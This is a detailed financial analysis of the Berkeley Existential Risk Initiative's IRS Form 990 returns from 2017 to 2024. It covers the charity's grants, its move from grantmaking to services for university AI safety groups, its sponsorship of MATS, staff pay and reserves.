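# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's finances in its Form 990 filings, 2017 to the present

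## What is BERI, and what do its tax returns show?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that supports researchers working to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another catastrophe from which civilisation could not recover. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017. Most of its help is practical. BERI hires contractors for research groups, pays their staff, buys what they need and administers their grants. Most of these groups are at universities, and many work on AI safety. In its early years BERI also made large grants to other charities, under a programme it has since closed.

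Like most larger tax-exempt organisations in the US, BERI files a public return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. Its returns for 2017 to 2024 record $35.4 million of revenue and $31.2 million of spending. The returns need careful reading because BERI raised nearly a quarter of that revenue in its first year and spent it over the next several, and because part of the later spending paid for MATS, a research training programme that has since become a separate organisation.

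### Why researchers inside a university use a charity outside it

In 2017 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety group at UC Berkeley, held its first workshop at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff could not help set it up. BERI hired an event coordinator for the workshop. It also lent CHAI a web developer to take over its website from a student. BERI (2017) described both jobs in a grant proposal to the foundation Open Philanthropy. It argued that a small charity can do such work more easily than a large institution because it can try several contractors on short projects before committing to one, decide quickly, and pay for things with few restrictions. BERI also hoped to take on software work that does little for young academics, who advance by publishing, but that contractors headed for industry would value as experience.

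The Long-Term Future Fund, an early donor, wrote in *March 2017* (2017) that a charity that belongs to no university has the further advantage of being able to serve several at once. BERI (2024) counted 37 university groups among its collaborators and described its work as unblocking tasks that are "difficult or impossible to accomplish through existing university administration channels". Its full-time core staff had just grown from one person to two. Yet according to Siviq, a site that republishes IRS data, BERI reported 30 employees on its 2023 return. The payroll included machine learning engineers, a policy analyst and the two directors of MATS, so the employee count is a poor guide to the size of BERI's core staff.

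In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 people at its partner groups to measure how much difference its help makes. It had helped most of them during the previous year, and 28 replied. They estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have gone more slowly or taken more of their own time. The respondents received BERI's help for free and chose to answer, so the figures probably overstate its effect. They are consistent with the kind of help BERI offers, which saves time more often than it makes a project possible.

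BERI's description of itself has changed. On its 2017 return, reproduced in Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI said its main strategy was to "take on ethical and legal responsibility, as a collaborator" for projects important to reducing existential risk. By its 2022 return, excerpted in Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, the main strategy was providing free services to university research groups. BERI's 2026 home page presents the university work alongside fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives money, employs staff and signs contracts for a project that has no legal entity of its own.

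### Who has run BERI

Critch was the first executive director, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. He was a volunteer with a full-time research job, and BERI wrote in the 2017 proposal that he wanted to spend at most one day a week managing the organization. The proposal included a part-time deputy director who might later replace him. In March 2018 Critch became CHAI's first research scientist, according to the *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had given him leave to help launch both CHAI and BERI. The next leadership change with a firm date was in 2020, when Sawyer Bernath took over, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

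It is unclear who held the title in 2018 and 2019. Critch may have kept it until Bernath succeeded him, since the CHAI post did not require him to give up a one-day-a-week role at BERI. A deputy may equally have taken it over in between, as expected in the proposal. The officer lists in the returns for those two years should show who held it.

Elizabeth Cooper, previously BERI's deputy director, probably succeeded Bernath in the winter of 2024–25. Bernath signed the 2023 return as executive director on 11 November 2024, and Cause IQ's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a profile with updates up to March 2025, lists Cooper in the post. The 2024 return, as Siviq reproduces it, lists both people as executive director at 40 hours a week and names Cooper as principal officer. They may not have shared the job, since a filer must list everyone who held office at any time in the year. Cooper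 was still running BERI in 2026, when it advertised for a deputy director who would report to Cooper and be ready to run the organisation within one to two years.

Critch is listed as a board member in all the recent filings. In 2024 he was the board's chair and BERI's president, working one hour a week without pay. The treasurer, Charles Jess Riedel, was also unpaid. The board had three voting members.

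### How to read the returns

A Form 990 describes an organisation's activities and accounts, with additional lettered schedules for particular subjects. In 2024 BERI reported revenue of $4,943,622 from contributions, $673,250 from programme service fees, $132,996 from investments and $8,403 from miscellaneous sources.

Filers report their expenses both by type, such as travel or salaries, and by function, which means programmes, management or fundraising. For 2024, BERI reported $7,148,128 for programmes, $413,157 for management and $4,176 for fundraising. Filers classify the expenses themselves, and one unusual item can distort the totals. BERI's 2023 management costs of $742,769 look high for a charity with two core staff, partly because they include $389,745 for "return of grant funds", money BERI handed back.

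The balance sheet lists what BERI owned and owed on 31 December. The difference is its net assets, which the form splits by whether donors have restricted their use. BERI ended 2024 with $4,309,432 in net assets, of which donors had restricted $3,417,934 to particular purposes or periods. The remaining $891,498 had no donor restrictions and would cover about six weeks of spending at the 2024 rate.

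Three schedules matter for BERI:

- **Schedule A** tests whether a charity draws enough of its support from the public. It also gives five years of contributions side by side.
- **Schedule B** lists large contributors. The public copy withholds their identities, and in the IRS data for BERI's 2024 return every name, address and amount reads "restricted".
- **Schedule I** covers grants within the US and names the organisations that received more than $5,000. Its coverage of BERI's giving varies greatly. The five organisations on the 2024 schedule account for 81% of all BERI's grants that year. The two on the 2023 schedule account for 8%, because most of the money went abroad or to individuals. Foreign grants belong on another schedule, F, where BERI reported them by world region.

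Timing causes the most confusion. BERI keeps its books on the accrual basis. Under US accounting rules, a charity counts an unconditional gift as revenue when the donor commits it, even if the money has to last for years, and counts each cost in the year it incurs it. Open Philanthropy, for instance, recommended a grant of $705,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI. If that grant was unconditional, all of it belonged in the first year's revenue, and the second year's costs then appeared with no revenue beside them. (Where a donor sets a condition, the money enters revenue only once the charity has met it.)

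A deficit on the return may therefore mean only that BERI is spending money on schedule. In 2024, its expenses exceeded its revenue by $1,807,190. Its donor-restricted net assets fell by $2,001,533 that year, while its unrestricted net assets rose by $194,343.

### Eight years of figures

The figures below are in US dollars for calendar years, and come from the returns as Siviq reproduces them.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Revenue minus expenses | Total assets, year end | Net assets, year end |
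|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 8,278,780 | 668,662 | 7,610,118 | 7,678,082 | 7,610,118 |
| 2018 | 1,668,068 | 3,839,522 | −2,171,454 | 5,875,157 | 5,438,664 |
| 2019 | 860,570 | 3,505,219 | −2,644,649 | 3,111,458 | 2,857,038 |
| 2020 | 1,951,993 | 2,804,516 | −852,523 | 2,092,656 | 2,004,515 |
| 2021 | 2,796,484 | 2,449,349 | 347,135 | 2,447,686 | 2,372,706 |
| 2022 | 6,862,246 | 3,434,694 | 3,427,552 | 6,024,691 | 5,800,258 |
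| 2023 | 7,268,852 | 6,952,488 | 316,364 | 6,992,306 | 6,116,622 |
| 2024 | 5,758,271 | 7,565,461 | −1,807,190 | 4,546,512 | 4,309,432 |
| **Total** | **35,445,264** | **31,219,911** | **4,225,353** | | |

When BERI wrote its 2017 proposal, it had about $50,000 available, including pledges and a $5,000 loan. It ended the year with $7.6 million, after a gift of about $5 million in December. Over the next three years it spent $5.7 million more than it took in, and its net assets fell to $2.0 million by the end of 2020. Revenue recovered sharply in 2022, and expenses doubled in 2023.

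BERI started with no assets in 2017, so its net assets at the end of 2024 should roughly equal its total revenue minus its total expenses over those years. From the table, that difference is $4,225,353. BERI reported net assets of $4,309,432, which is $84,079 more.

The whole gap comes from two years. In 2021 net assets rose by $21,056 more than revenue and expenses explain, because BERI had recovered grants from earlier years. In 2019 they ended $63,023 higher than revenue and expenses explain, and the cause is unknown. Form 990 has a reconciliation section for changes that bypass revenue and expenses, such as corrections to earlier years and unrealised gains on investments. A correction to the 2018 accounts or more recovered grants could have caused the 2019 difference. It is about 2% of BERI's net assets at the end of 2019, too small to alter any trend in the table.

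### What each source can show

The returns are the best evidence for totals, officers' pay and grants to US organisations. BERI's executive director reviews each return, and every board member must then approve it individually. The returns do not break down BERI's finances by research group, so they cannot show how much it spent on a group such as CHAI in a given year.

Audited financial statements give more assurance than tax returns because an outside accountant has tested the records behind them, and their notes can explain restrictions and adjustments that a return does not. For 2023 and 2024, the revenue and expense totals on BERI's returns match the audited totals to the dollar. BERI's *Transparency* page lists no statements for 2018, and the 2019 statements had only a review, in which an accountant asks questions and looks for implausible figures without testing the records. The unexplained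 $63,023 arose in these years. The same page links to annual reports for 2020 to 2023, which describe BERI's activities and can show what a line of spending was for, though BERI chose what to include.

Other sites repackage this material. ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer carries IRS data for returns processed since 2012, though ProPublica warns that amended returns may be missing. The Donations List Website compiles gifts that donors or recipients have made public. It can identify donors whose names Schedule B hides, but it omits unannounced gifts, and its dates may not match the year in which BERI counted the revenue. Siviq's pages are convenient, but their summaries are sometimes wrong. The checklist for 2023 has "No" beside audited financial statements, while the IRS data further down the same page has "true". Where the two disagree, the IRS data is more reliable.

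BERI has usually filed in the second half of the following year. According to Cause IQ, the IRS received the 2019 return on 29 September 2020, the 2020 return on 26 October 2021, the 2021 return on 18 August 2022, the 2022 return on 8 November 2023 and the 2023 return on 11 November 2024. With the standard extension, a calendar-year filer has until mid-November. The 2024 return seems to have missed that deadline. Comparing its IRS number with those of other returns suggests that the IRS received it around 27 January 2026. It appears to be an original return, not an amendment, because its data has no entry for the form's amended-return box.

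Cause IQ also records that California's charity registry listed BERI as "delinquent" in March 2025, with the status "may not operate or solicit for charitable purposes". A charity can become delinquent because of late or missing paperwork. The entry gives no reason, and California did not revoke BERI's state tax exemption.

No 2025 return had appeared in the public databases by November 2026, when Charity Navigator's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* was still based on the 2024 return. BERI may have filed by then, since such sites lag. Cause IQ, for example, added the 2023 return two months after the IRS received it. The only public figure for 2025 comes from Cooper, who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, as elizabethcooper, that BERI "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025". Cooper did not specify whether BERI received or made those grants, so the figure cannot be used as either revenue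 or expenses.

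## How did BERI stop being mainly a grantmaker?

BERI originally planned, in 2017, to provide services to researchers, and its grants stayed fairly small until a donor gave it about $5 million for grants at the end of that year. It spent most of its opening surplus over the next three years. In 2019 it began handing much of its grantmaking to a new fund, and in 2022 it closed the last of its original grant programmes.

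### A plan for services, a gift for grants

In its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI offered researchers "administrative, logistical, technical, and occasionally financial support". It asked for $403,890 for a year and a half, with $162,490 for its own core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. The contractors would include an event coordinator, an illustrator, someone to typeset papers, and a machine learning engineer to reproduce published results and turn theoretical algorithms into working code. With another $245,810, BERI would have found these contractors more work, at CHAI or elsewhere. BERI mentioned grants, such as money to sponsor visiting researchers, only as one of many possible extras.

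Open Philanthropy gave the full $403,890 in July 2017, according to Timelines Wiki. Spread evenly over 18 months, that is about $270,000 a year. BERI's expenses in 2018 were $3.84 million, 14 times as much.

Grants made up most of the difference. BERI announced a grants programme in September 2017, and in December Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who helped develop Skype, gave the programme about $5 million. BERI ended 2017 with a $7.6 million surplus because it had almost no time to spend the gift before its books closed.

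### Who received the grants

Timelines Wiki compiled the grants of 2017 and early 2018 largely from BERI's updates, and MIRI (2019) announced the largest grant to MIRI. The later entries in this table come from Siviq's and Intellispect's copies of the 2021 and 2022 returns.

| Date | Recipient | Amount ($) | Purpose or occasion |
|---|---|---:|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | 100,000 | First grants of the programme |
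| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | 100,000 | First grants of the programme |
| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | 50,000 | Not specified |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | 20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | 100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality | 100,000 | Not specified |
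| January 2018 | Center for Applied Rationality | 800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | Center for Applied Rationality | 100,000 | LessWrong 2.0, an online forum |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | 5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |
| April 2019 | MIRI | 600,000 | Not specified |
| 2021 | Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs | 531,227 | "Survival and Flourishing" |
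| 2022 | Center for Applied Rationality | 70,125 | "Lightcone infrastructure" |
| 2022 | Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs | 20,996 | "Survival and Flourishing" |

The $50,000 to the Future of Life Institute may be part of the $100,000 from the month before. The three grants to MIRI total $800,000, which is consistent with MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, which lists BERI among the contributors of at least $500,000.

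Several recipients had close ties to BERI. Critch had worked at MIRI, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, ran one of BERI's programmes as a volunteer.

The table accounts for only $1.5 million of about $5.3 million in grants from 2018 to 2020. The $5.3 million is Intellispect's total for 2018 to 2022 (18 grants worth $5,923,837) minus the three grants in the 2021 and 2022 returns.

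A second database, Impala, supplies much of the missing information. It lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as the largest recipient of BERI's grants, with $2.5 million, followed by CFAR with $1.7 million. Impala gives no years, but BERI must have paid the foundation between 2018 and 2020. BERI's total spending in 2017 was less than $2.5 million, as were its grants to US organisations in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the 2024 schedule does not list the foundation. The CFAR figure is about $0.6 million more than the table shows, so CFAR probably received at least one more large grant in the same period.

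BERI also made grants to individuals, whose names do not appear in the returns. It held its first competition for these grants, called "Project Grants", in the autumn of 2018. BERI meant them for people who could do valuable work with less oversight than a typical contractor would need. Grantees proposed their own projects instead of doing tasks set by BERI or a research group, as contractors did. Three of the 2018 project grants were still running in 2021.

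### Were the deficits planned?

BERI's deficits from 2018 to 2020 used up about three quarters of the 2017 surplus. BERI spent most of this money as Tallinn had intended. He had given the $5 million for grants, and BERI awarded CFAR $800,000 the next month.

In 2020, BERI received $1,951,993 in revenue, granted $1,555,319 and spent $1,249,197 on other costs, which left a deficit of $852,523. Without the grants, it would have had a surplus of about $700,000.

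Only a minimum is available for BERI's grants in 2018 and 2019. At least $3.75 million of the $5.3 million in grants to US organisations dates from those two years, even if the $5.3 million includes every dollar that BERI granted in 2020. That minimum equals 78% of the two years' combined deficit of $4.82 million. Grants to individuals and foreign organisations would add to it.

Weak fundraising may explain some of the rest. Revenue fell to $860,570 in 2019, the lowest of any year. The 2018 revenue of $1,668,068 may also overstate BERI's fundraising, because Schedule A of the 2021 return shows only $698,695 of contributions for 2018. It shows $7,552,565 for 2017, also less than that year's revenue. Schedule A omits both gains from asset sales and gifts that a charity classes as unusual, and either could explain the difference.

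It is harder to tell whether BERI planned to spend the money this quickly. BERI's published annual reports begin with 2020, so they don't compare budgets with results for 2018 and 2019, when the deficits were largest. But BERI was not close to running out of money when the deficits ended. It had $877,719 without donor restrictions at the end of 2020, enough to cover eight months of its costs other than grants.

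### The handover to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In August 2019 BERI announced that one or more separate teams or processes would take over its role in making grants to charities from Tallinn's donations. Griffes (2019) shared the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. Critch, who had been "instrumental" in making the grants, would oversee the change and probably stay on as an independent adviser to Tallinn. BERI understood that Tallinn would keep funding work on existential risk through other organisations.

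Two weeks later, in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*, Habryka (2019) invited applications to a new fund that was taking over a large part of BERI's grantmaking. Habryka, who was helping to distribute the money, wrote that the fund planned to give $1 million to $2 million in its first round. The fund could make grants only to charities.

BERI gave no reason for the handover in the text that Griffes posted. A likely reason is that the grantmaking did not depend on BERI, since Tallinn supplied the money, Critch helped decide where it went, and both could continue elsewhere. BERI's staff could then concentrate on services, which other donors were willing to fund. In January 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 to help BERI establish new collaborations. Open Philanthropy's larger two-year grant for the work with CHAI included a year of support for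 machine learning researchers BERI had hired.

Some of BERI's remaining grant money probably moved to the new fund along with the work. Longterm Wiki lists "SFF DAF" as the source of a grant from the first round. A DAF, or donor-advised fund, is an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants while the charity remains the legal giver. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation runs many of these accounts, so the $2.5 million BERI paid it may well have financed the fund. If so, over 40% of the fall in BERI's net assets from 2018 to 2020 came from transferring money to another charity, which then chose the final recipients.

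The payments to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a California charity that acts as a fiscal sponsor, are better documented. BERI described its $531,227 grant in 2021 as "regranting related to existential risk reduction", but listed the purpose on Schedule I as "Survival and Flourishing", without the word "Fund". The money may therefore have gone to a related project with a similar name rather than the fund that Habryka described.

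No figure is available for any payments to the sponsor in 2019 and 2020, but they cannot have been very large. Subtracting the grants to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, CFAR and MIRI from the $5.3 million leaves roughly $0.6 million to $0.7 million for all other US organisations on the 2018 to 2020 schedules combined.

The handover did not cover grants to individuals. BERI said in 2019 that it would keep administering the ones connected with its university collaborations. It had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to fund another open competition like the one in 2018.

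### When services overtook grants

Grants were more than half of BERI's spending until 2020 and a quarter of it in 2021. The 2017 figures in the table are the grants BERI announced, given as a range because of the possible overlap at the Future of Life Institute. The 2018 and 2019 figures are the minimum worked out above.

| Year | Grants ($) | Expenses ($) | Grants as share of expenses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
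| 2017 | 420,000–470,000 | 668,662 | 63–70% |
| 2018 and 2019 together | at least 3,746,170 | 7,344,741 | at least 51% |
| 2020 | 1,555,319 | 2,804,516 | 55% |
| 2021 | 605,082 | 2,449,349 | 25% |
| 2022 | 515,920 | 3,434,694 | 15% |

Grants' share of BERI's spending fell to 25% in 2021 because grants fell by $950,000 and other spending rose by $595,000. The 25% overstates how much grantmaking BERI still did, because the single payment to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs made up 88% of the grant money. Apart from that payment, the grants programme cost $736 for the whole year. The collaborations programme, which provides free services to research groups, cost $1,834,579, including only $73,855 of grants.

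BERI's own running totals for these services show the same change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, BERI reported that it had provided over $1 million in support to university groups since 2017. This was far less than it had granted to other charities. By 2022 the total was over $4 million, according to elizabethcooper.

BERI had changed its mission statement by its 2021 return. The old wording, about "ethical and legal responsibility" for projects, was broad enough to cover both hiring an engineer for CHAI and paying for someone else's project. The new wording, about free services to university groups, is closer to the 2017 proposal, in which BERI expected to work mainly with universities. The new wording came after the decision to give up Tallinn's grantmaking, so it probably described a change BERI had already made.

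### Closing the last programmes

Two smaller bodies from the grantmaking years survived until 2022. One was the BERI Support Fund, which BERI had set up as a separate charity in January 2018. Timelines Wiki lists its purpose as more oversight of grantmaking, with a question about how this would work. The fund was always small. Cause IQ records no full-time employees and a Form 990-EZ, the short return for organisations with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000. In 2021 BERI spent $2,238 on a group of activities that included the fund, and received $16,680 from a related organisation, probably the Support Fund passing on some of its money before it closed.

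Salamon managed the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative (BAXCI), a programme that BERI announced in April 2018 without publishing specific plans.

On its 2022 return, BERI reported closing the Support Fund and granting BAXCI's remaining money to another organisation "to support a similar program". It also reported that it had finished administering the grants programme's last grants to individuals, closed the programme and passed on what was left.

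Schedule I for 2022 lists only two grants. The $70,125 to CFAR was for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and supports the Bay Area community working on existential risk. This was very probably BAXCI's remaining money. The $20,996 to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs for "Survival and Flourishing" would then be the remainder of the grants programme. Both matches are based on the grants' stated purposes, because BERI did not link the amounts to programmes on the return.

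BERI's other grants in 2022 were larger. It gave $126,500 to individuals in the US, up from $9,100 the year before, and $298,299 to organisations and individuals abroad combined. Since BERI was winding up its own competition and had kept the grants tied to university collaborations, most of this money probably supported its partner groups' work.

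## Why did BERI's spending triple after 2021, and what did it pay for?

BERI spent $2.45 million in 2021 and $7.57 million in 2024. MATS, the training programme it housed, accounts for $3.2 million of the $5.1 million increase. Spending on university research groups, BERI's main work, roughly doubled.

The table shows each programme's cost in dollars, taken from Siviq's reproductions of the returns. BERI reported its university work as one programme in 2021 but later listed trial collaborations separately.

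| Programme | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATS | – | 3,722,621 | 3,219,325 | +3,219,325 |
| Main university collaborations | 1,834,579 | 2,262,810 | 3,732,201 | +1,897,622 |
| Trial collaborations | – | 220,664 | 196,602 | +196,602 |
| Closed grants programme and small projects | 534,201 | – | – | −534,201 |
| Management and fundraising | 80,569 | 746,393 | 417,333 | +336,764 |
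| **Total** | **2,449,349** | **6,952,488** | **7,565,461** | **+5,116,112** |

### What BERI did for MATS

MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, pairs scholars with mentors in AI alignment, interpretability and governance. The scholars do research for ten weeks and attend talks and workshops with other AI safety researchers in Berkeley.

BERI was MATS's fiscal sponsor, so BERI's accounts included MATS's grants, staff costs and other bills. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $2,641,368 to BERI for its collaboration with AI Safety Support on MATS. In 2023 BERI employed MATS's co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who earned $155,465 and $143,237 including benefits.

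BERI first listed MATS as a separate programme on its 2023 return, and MATS cost more that year than all the university collaborations combined. BERI does not split each programme's costs by type, but its overall spending suggests what the MATS money paid for. The 2022 figures here, in dollars, come from Intellispect.

| Type of spending | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff | 523,044 | 948,456 | 2,106,538 | 1,513,517 |
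| Contractors and similar services | 1,072,313 | 1,018,204 | 910,289 | 1,253,006 |
| Travel | 44,331 | 323,968 | 1,573,815 | 1,195,984 |
| Premises and events | 16,815 | 256,427 | 678,868 | 412,016 |
| Grants | 605,082 | 515,920 | 847,312 | 2,541,655 |
| Everything else | 187,764 | 371,719 | 835,666 | 649,283 |

Contractors were BERI's largest cost in 2021. Spending on them changed little over the next two years, while staff and travel costs each rose by more than $1.5 million. MATS gathers scholars in one city for ten weeks and needs flights, housing and offices for them, so it probably caused much of the growth in travel and premises costs. The end of pandemic restrictions would have raised travel costs too, especially in 2022.

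MATS also made grants through BERI, worth $541,552 in 2023. BERI's grants within the US totaled $228,976 that year, so at least $312,576 of the MATS money went abroad.

### When MATS left

MATS's *Financial Transparency* dates BERI's sponsorship of the programme to before 2024. The new charity, MATS Research Inc, links to a 2023 Form 990-N, the brief notice that very small organisations file, so it seems to have existed by the end of 2023 with little or no income.

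BERI kept paying for the programme after that. Excluding grants, it spent $1,586,325 on MATS in 2024, almost exactly half the 2023 figure. Neither co-director received more than $100,000 from BERI that year. Both facts are consistent with a handover around the middle of 2024, after the legal separation.

The payments to the new charity are also consistent with this. MATS records $1,000 from BERI on 29 January, $499,000 on 2 February, and $500,000 each on 10 May and 3 June. Eight days later, MATS received $3 million directly from another funder.

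These four payments total $1,500,000, but BERI reported granting MATS Research Inc $1,521,400 in 2024. The cause of the $21,400 difference is unknown. MATS lists only cash under these payments, so BERI's figure may include something else, such as equipment.

The transfer makes BERI look like a grantmaker again. Grants were 34% of its expenses in 2024, up from 12% in 2023. The other grants were 13% of total expenses, or 17% of expenses excluding the transfer.

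BERI's reported expenses rose by 9% in 2024, but the totals include grant money that BERI returned ($389,745 in 2023 and $16,509 in 2024) and, in 2024, the MATS transfer. Without these items, spending fell by 8%, from $6.56 million to $6.03 million.

### What the university groups received

According to Siviq's copy of the return, BERI's main partners in 2024 were groups at UC Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, UMass Amherst, Stanford and Princeton. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post by Sawyer Bernath, BERI's executive director at the time, gives examples of the help such groups get, including hiring a software engineer or copy editor, paying for monthly software subscriptions, paying contractors in other countries, and hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice.

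BERI's help to a research group can be as small as one part-time assistant. In 2026 it advertised for one to support research operations, publications and outreach at Jaime Fernández Fisac's Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton. The job was initially for six months, at 10 hours a week and $35 to $50 an hour, so wages for that period would total $9,100 to $13,000.

Other collaborations are much larger. In February 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a $713,000 grant to BERI for work on AI standards and frameworks for managing AI risks, according to Longterm Wiki. A separate grant funded related work at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research centre at UC Berkeley. Anthony Barrett, BERI's senior policy analyst, probably did much of this work. His job title fits it, and he is listed in BERI's return for 2022, the year Open Philanthropy first supported the project.

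The trial programme is for a wider range of academics, who apply to join. In one call for applications, BERI offered to buy equipment, software and food, give researchers an Uber account and hire experts to support their research. Trials cost about $200,000 a year, so they account for little of the growth in spending.

BERI's spending grew partly because it took on more partners. It had 14 university collaborations at the time of its January 2022 survey, 22 by July and 37 by early 2024. In 2023, it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any earlier year.

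In 2024 the main programme's costs rose by $1.47 million. Grants made within the programme account for $558,305 of the increase, and the rest went on services and other direct costs, which rose by 46%.

BERI also bought equipment for this work, and it spreads the cost over several years as depreciation, so each year's expenses include only part of it. The equipment BERI owned at the end of 2021 had cost $25,836, and the equipment it owned at the end of 2024 had cost $708,508. Depreciation came to $174,545 in 2024. BERI does not name the equipment or the groups using it.

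### Who received grants in 2023 and 2024

Besides MATS Research Inc, BERI listed four US organisations on its 2024 grants schedule:

- The International Association for Safe & Ethical AI received $250,000.
- Stanford University also received $250,000.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received $24,655.
- Rethink Priorities received $16,000 as the fiscal sponsor of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

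BERI described all five payments as subgrants, which usually means passing on part of a grant from someone else. They differ from its early grants, which Jaan Tallinn had funded as a separate programme.

BERI gave another $193,600 to individuals in the US and sent $286,000 abroad. Of the money sent abroad, $66,000 went to 62 individuals, mostly in Europe or sub-Saharan Africa, an average of just over $1,000 each. BERI described at least some of these payments as prizes. The other $220,000 went to Europe, presumably to organisations.

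Siviq's copy of the 2023 return lists $40,380 to the Centre for Effective Altruism for "new project research" and a $26,000 subgrant to UC Berkeley. BERI also gave $160,793 to individuals in the US. Foreign grants came to $618,336, nearly all in Europe. BERI seems to have entered some of this foreign money twice, once under organisations and once under individuals, so the split between them is unclear.

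### New income from fees

BERI reported no programme service revenue in 2021 or 2022, then $279,826 in 2023 and $673,250 in 2024. On Form 990, this category covers money a charity earns by carrying out its charitable work, such as tuition at a school. BERI described the revenue only as "program services" and did not say who paid it.

BERI provides its standard services to university groups for free, so other clients may have paid the fees. These could have been administrative charges to sponsored projects, which are common among fiscal sponsors, or payments for specific research or training. BERI's accounts receivable, the money that customers and others owed it, rose from $142 at the end of 2022 to $391,591 at the end of 2024, which is consistent with BERI having begun to send invoices.

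But BERI classified this money inconsistently. On Schedule A, which tests public support, it reported contributions of $7,154,637 for 2023 and $5,616,872 for 2024. Each figure equals that year's contributions plus programme service revenue. Schedule A has a separate line for income from a charity's own services, so either BERI put fees on the wrong line or some of the "fees" were closer to grants. Either way, the new category does not establish that BERI had built up a business selling services.

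### Staff and pay

BERI's payroll grew much faster than its core staff. In October 2024 BERI was advertising for only its second core hire in five years.

All amounts below are in dollars. Staff costs include payroll taxes and benefits, while the individual figures are base pay.

| Year | Employees | All staff costs | "Officers" line | Bernath | Barrett |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | – | 425,328 | – | – | – |
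| 2021 | 13 | 523,044 | 103,962 | 95,061 | – |
| 2022 | 17 | 948,456 | 123,345 | 116,251 | 179,593 |
| 2023 | 30 | 2,106,538 | 978,594 | 134,116 | 191,652 |
| 2024 | 36 | 1,513,517 | 691,839 | 150,352 | 212,733 |

In 2024 the number of employees rose by six to 36, while staff costs fell by 28%. The Form 990 figure includes everyone who was on the payroll at any point in the year. It therefore probably includes MATS staff who moved to the new charity, and BERI probably had fewer than 36 employees by December.

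The returns also list the number of people working abroad, whom Siviq labels "employees". The 2023 figure is 33, more than BERI's entire staff of 30. The form's column includes contractors and agents, who are not part of the employee total.

Bernath's base pay rose by 58% between 2021 and 2024, but Barrett earned more in each year that both appear. At least one machine learning engineer also earned more than Bernath every year, including Cody Wild ($106,134 in 2021) and Cooper ($127,500 in 2024). BERI hires specialists for particular projects, often with money given for them, and their salaries probably depend more on the job and its grant than on rank within BERI.

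The "officers" line, which covers officers, directors, trustees and key employees, was close to Bernath's pay alone in 2022. In 2023 it equalled the combined pay and benefits of six people: Bernath, Barrett, the two MATS co-directors and two machine learning engineers. Bernath's share was $141,933, and BERI had marked the other five as highly paid employees, not officers. The jump in this line therefore does not mean that BERI's leaders received a large raise.

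The 2024 line has the same problem. The two executive directors, Bernath and Cooper, received $289,963 of that amount, and Barrett and an engineer received the rest. Siviq's "top officer pay" is also wrong in both years because it uses the pay of Barrett, who was not an officer.

### The money BERI gave back

Excluding the returned grant money, BERI's management costs in 2023 were $353,024, or about 5% of expenses instead of 11%. The equivalent share in 2024 was also about 5%, so the 11% figure does not reflect a temporary rise in administrative costs.

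BERI did not name the funder it repaid or explain the repayment on its 2023 Form 990. It announced separately, in a post titled *BERI returns all FTX funds*, that after settlement proceedings it had returned the money it received from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

There isn't enough evidence to connect the two. The EA Forum page on BERI says it had received $100,000 by July 2022 from the Future Fund, which FTX's founders financed. That is about a quarter of the sum on the 2023 return. BERI may have received more FTX money than the page lists, repaid another funder as well, or settled with FTX in a different year.

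### How much BERI was free to spend

Most of the money BERI held after 2021 was for particular projects. Its net assets at the end of each year, in dollars, were:

| Year | With donor restrictions | Without donor restrictions | Unrestricted share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 1,126,796 | 877,719 | 44% |
| 2021 | 1,900,588 | 472,118 | 20% |
| 2022 | 5,075,587 | 724,671 | 12% |
| 2023 | 5,419,467 | 697,155 | 11% |
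| 2024 | 3,417,934 | 891,498 | 21% |

BERI's revenue exceeded its expenses by $3.43 million in 2022, but $3.17 million of that went into restricted funds, so the surplus added little that BERI could spend as it chose. In 2021, BERI's unrestricted funds fell by $405,601 even though it had a surplus of $347,135.

Even the $891,498 at the end of 2024 may overstate BERI's free cash. Its net assets included equipment worth $385,903, which it would have had to sell before using that money for salaries. If all the equipment was unrestricted, subtracting its value leaves about $506,000.

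The $506,000 reserve is small for an organisation that spent $7.57 million in a year, but restricted grants pay for most of the projects. BERI's management costs in 2024, excluding returned money, were $396,648, so the reserve would have covered them for about 15 months. It would not have kept the full core operation going that long, because BERI also charges some core staff time to programmes.

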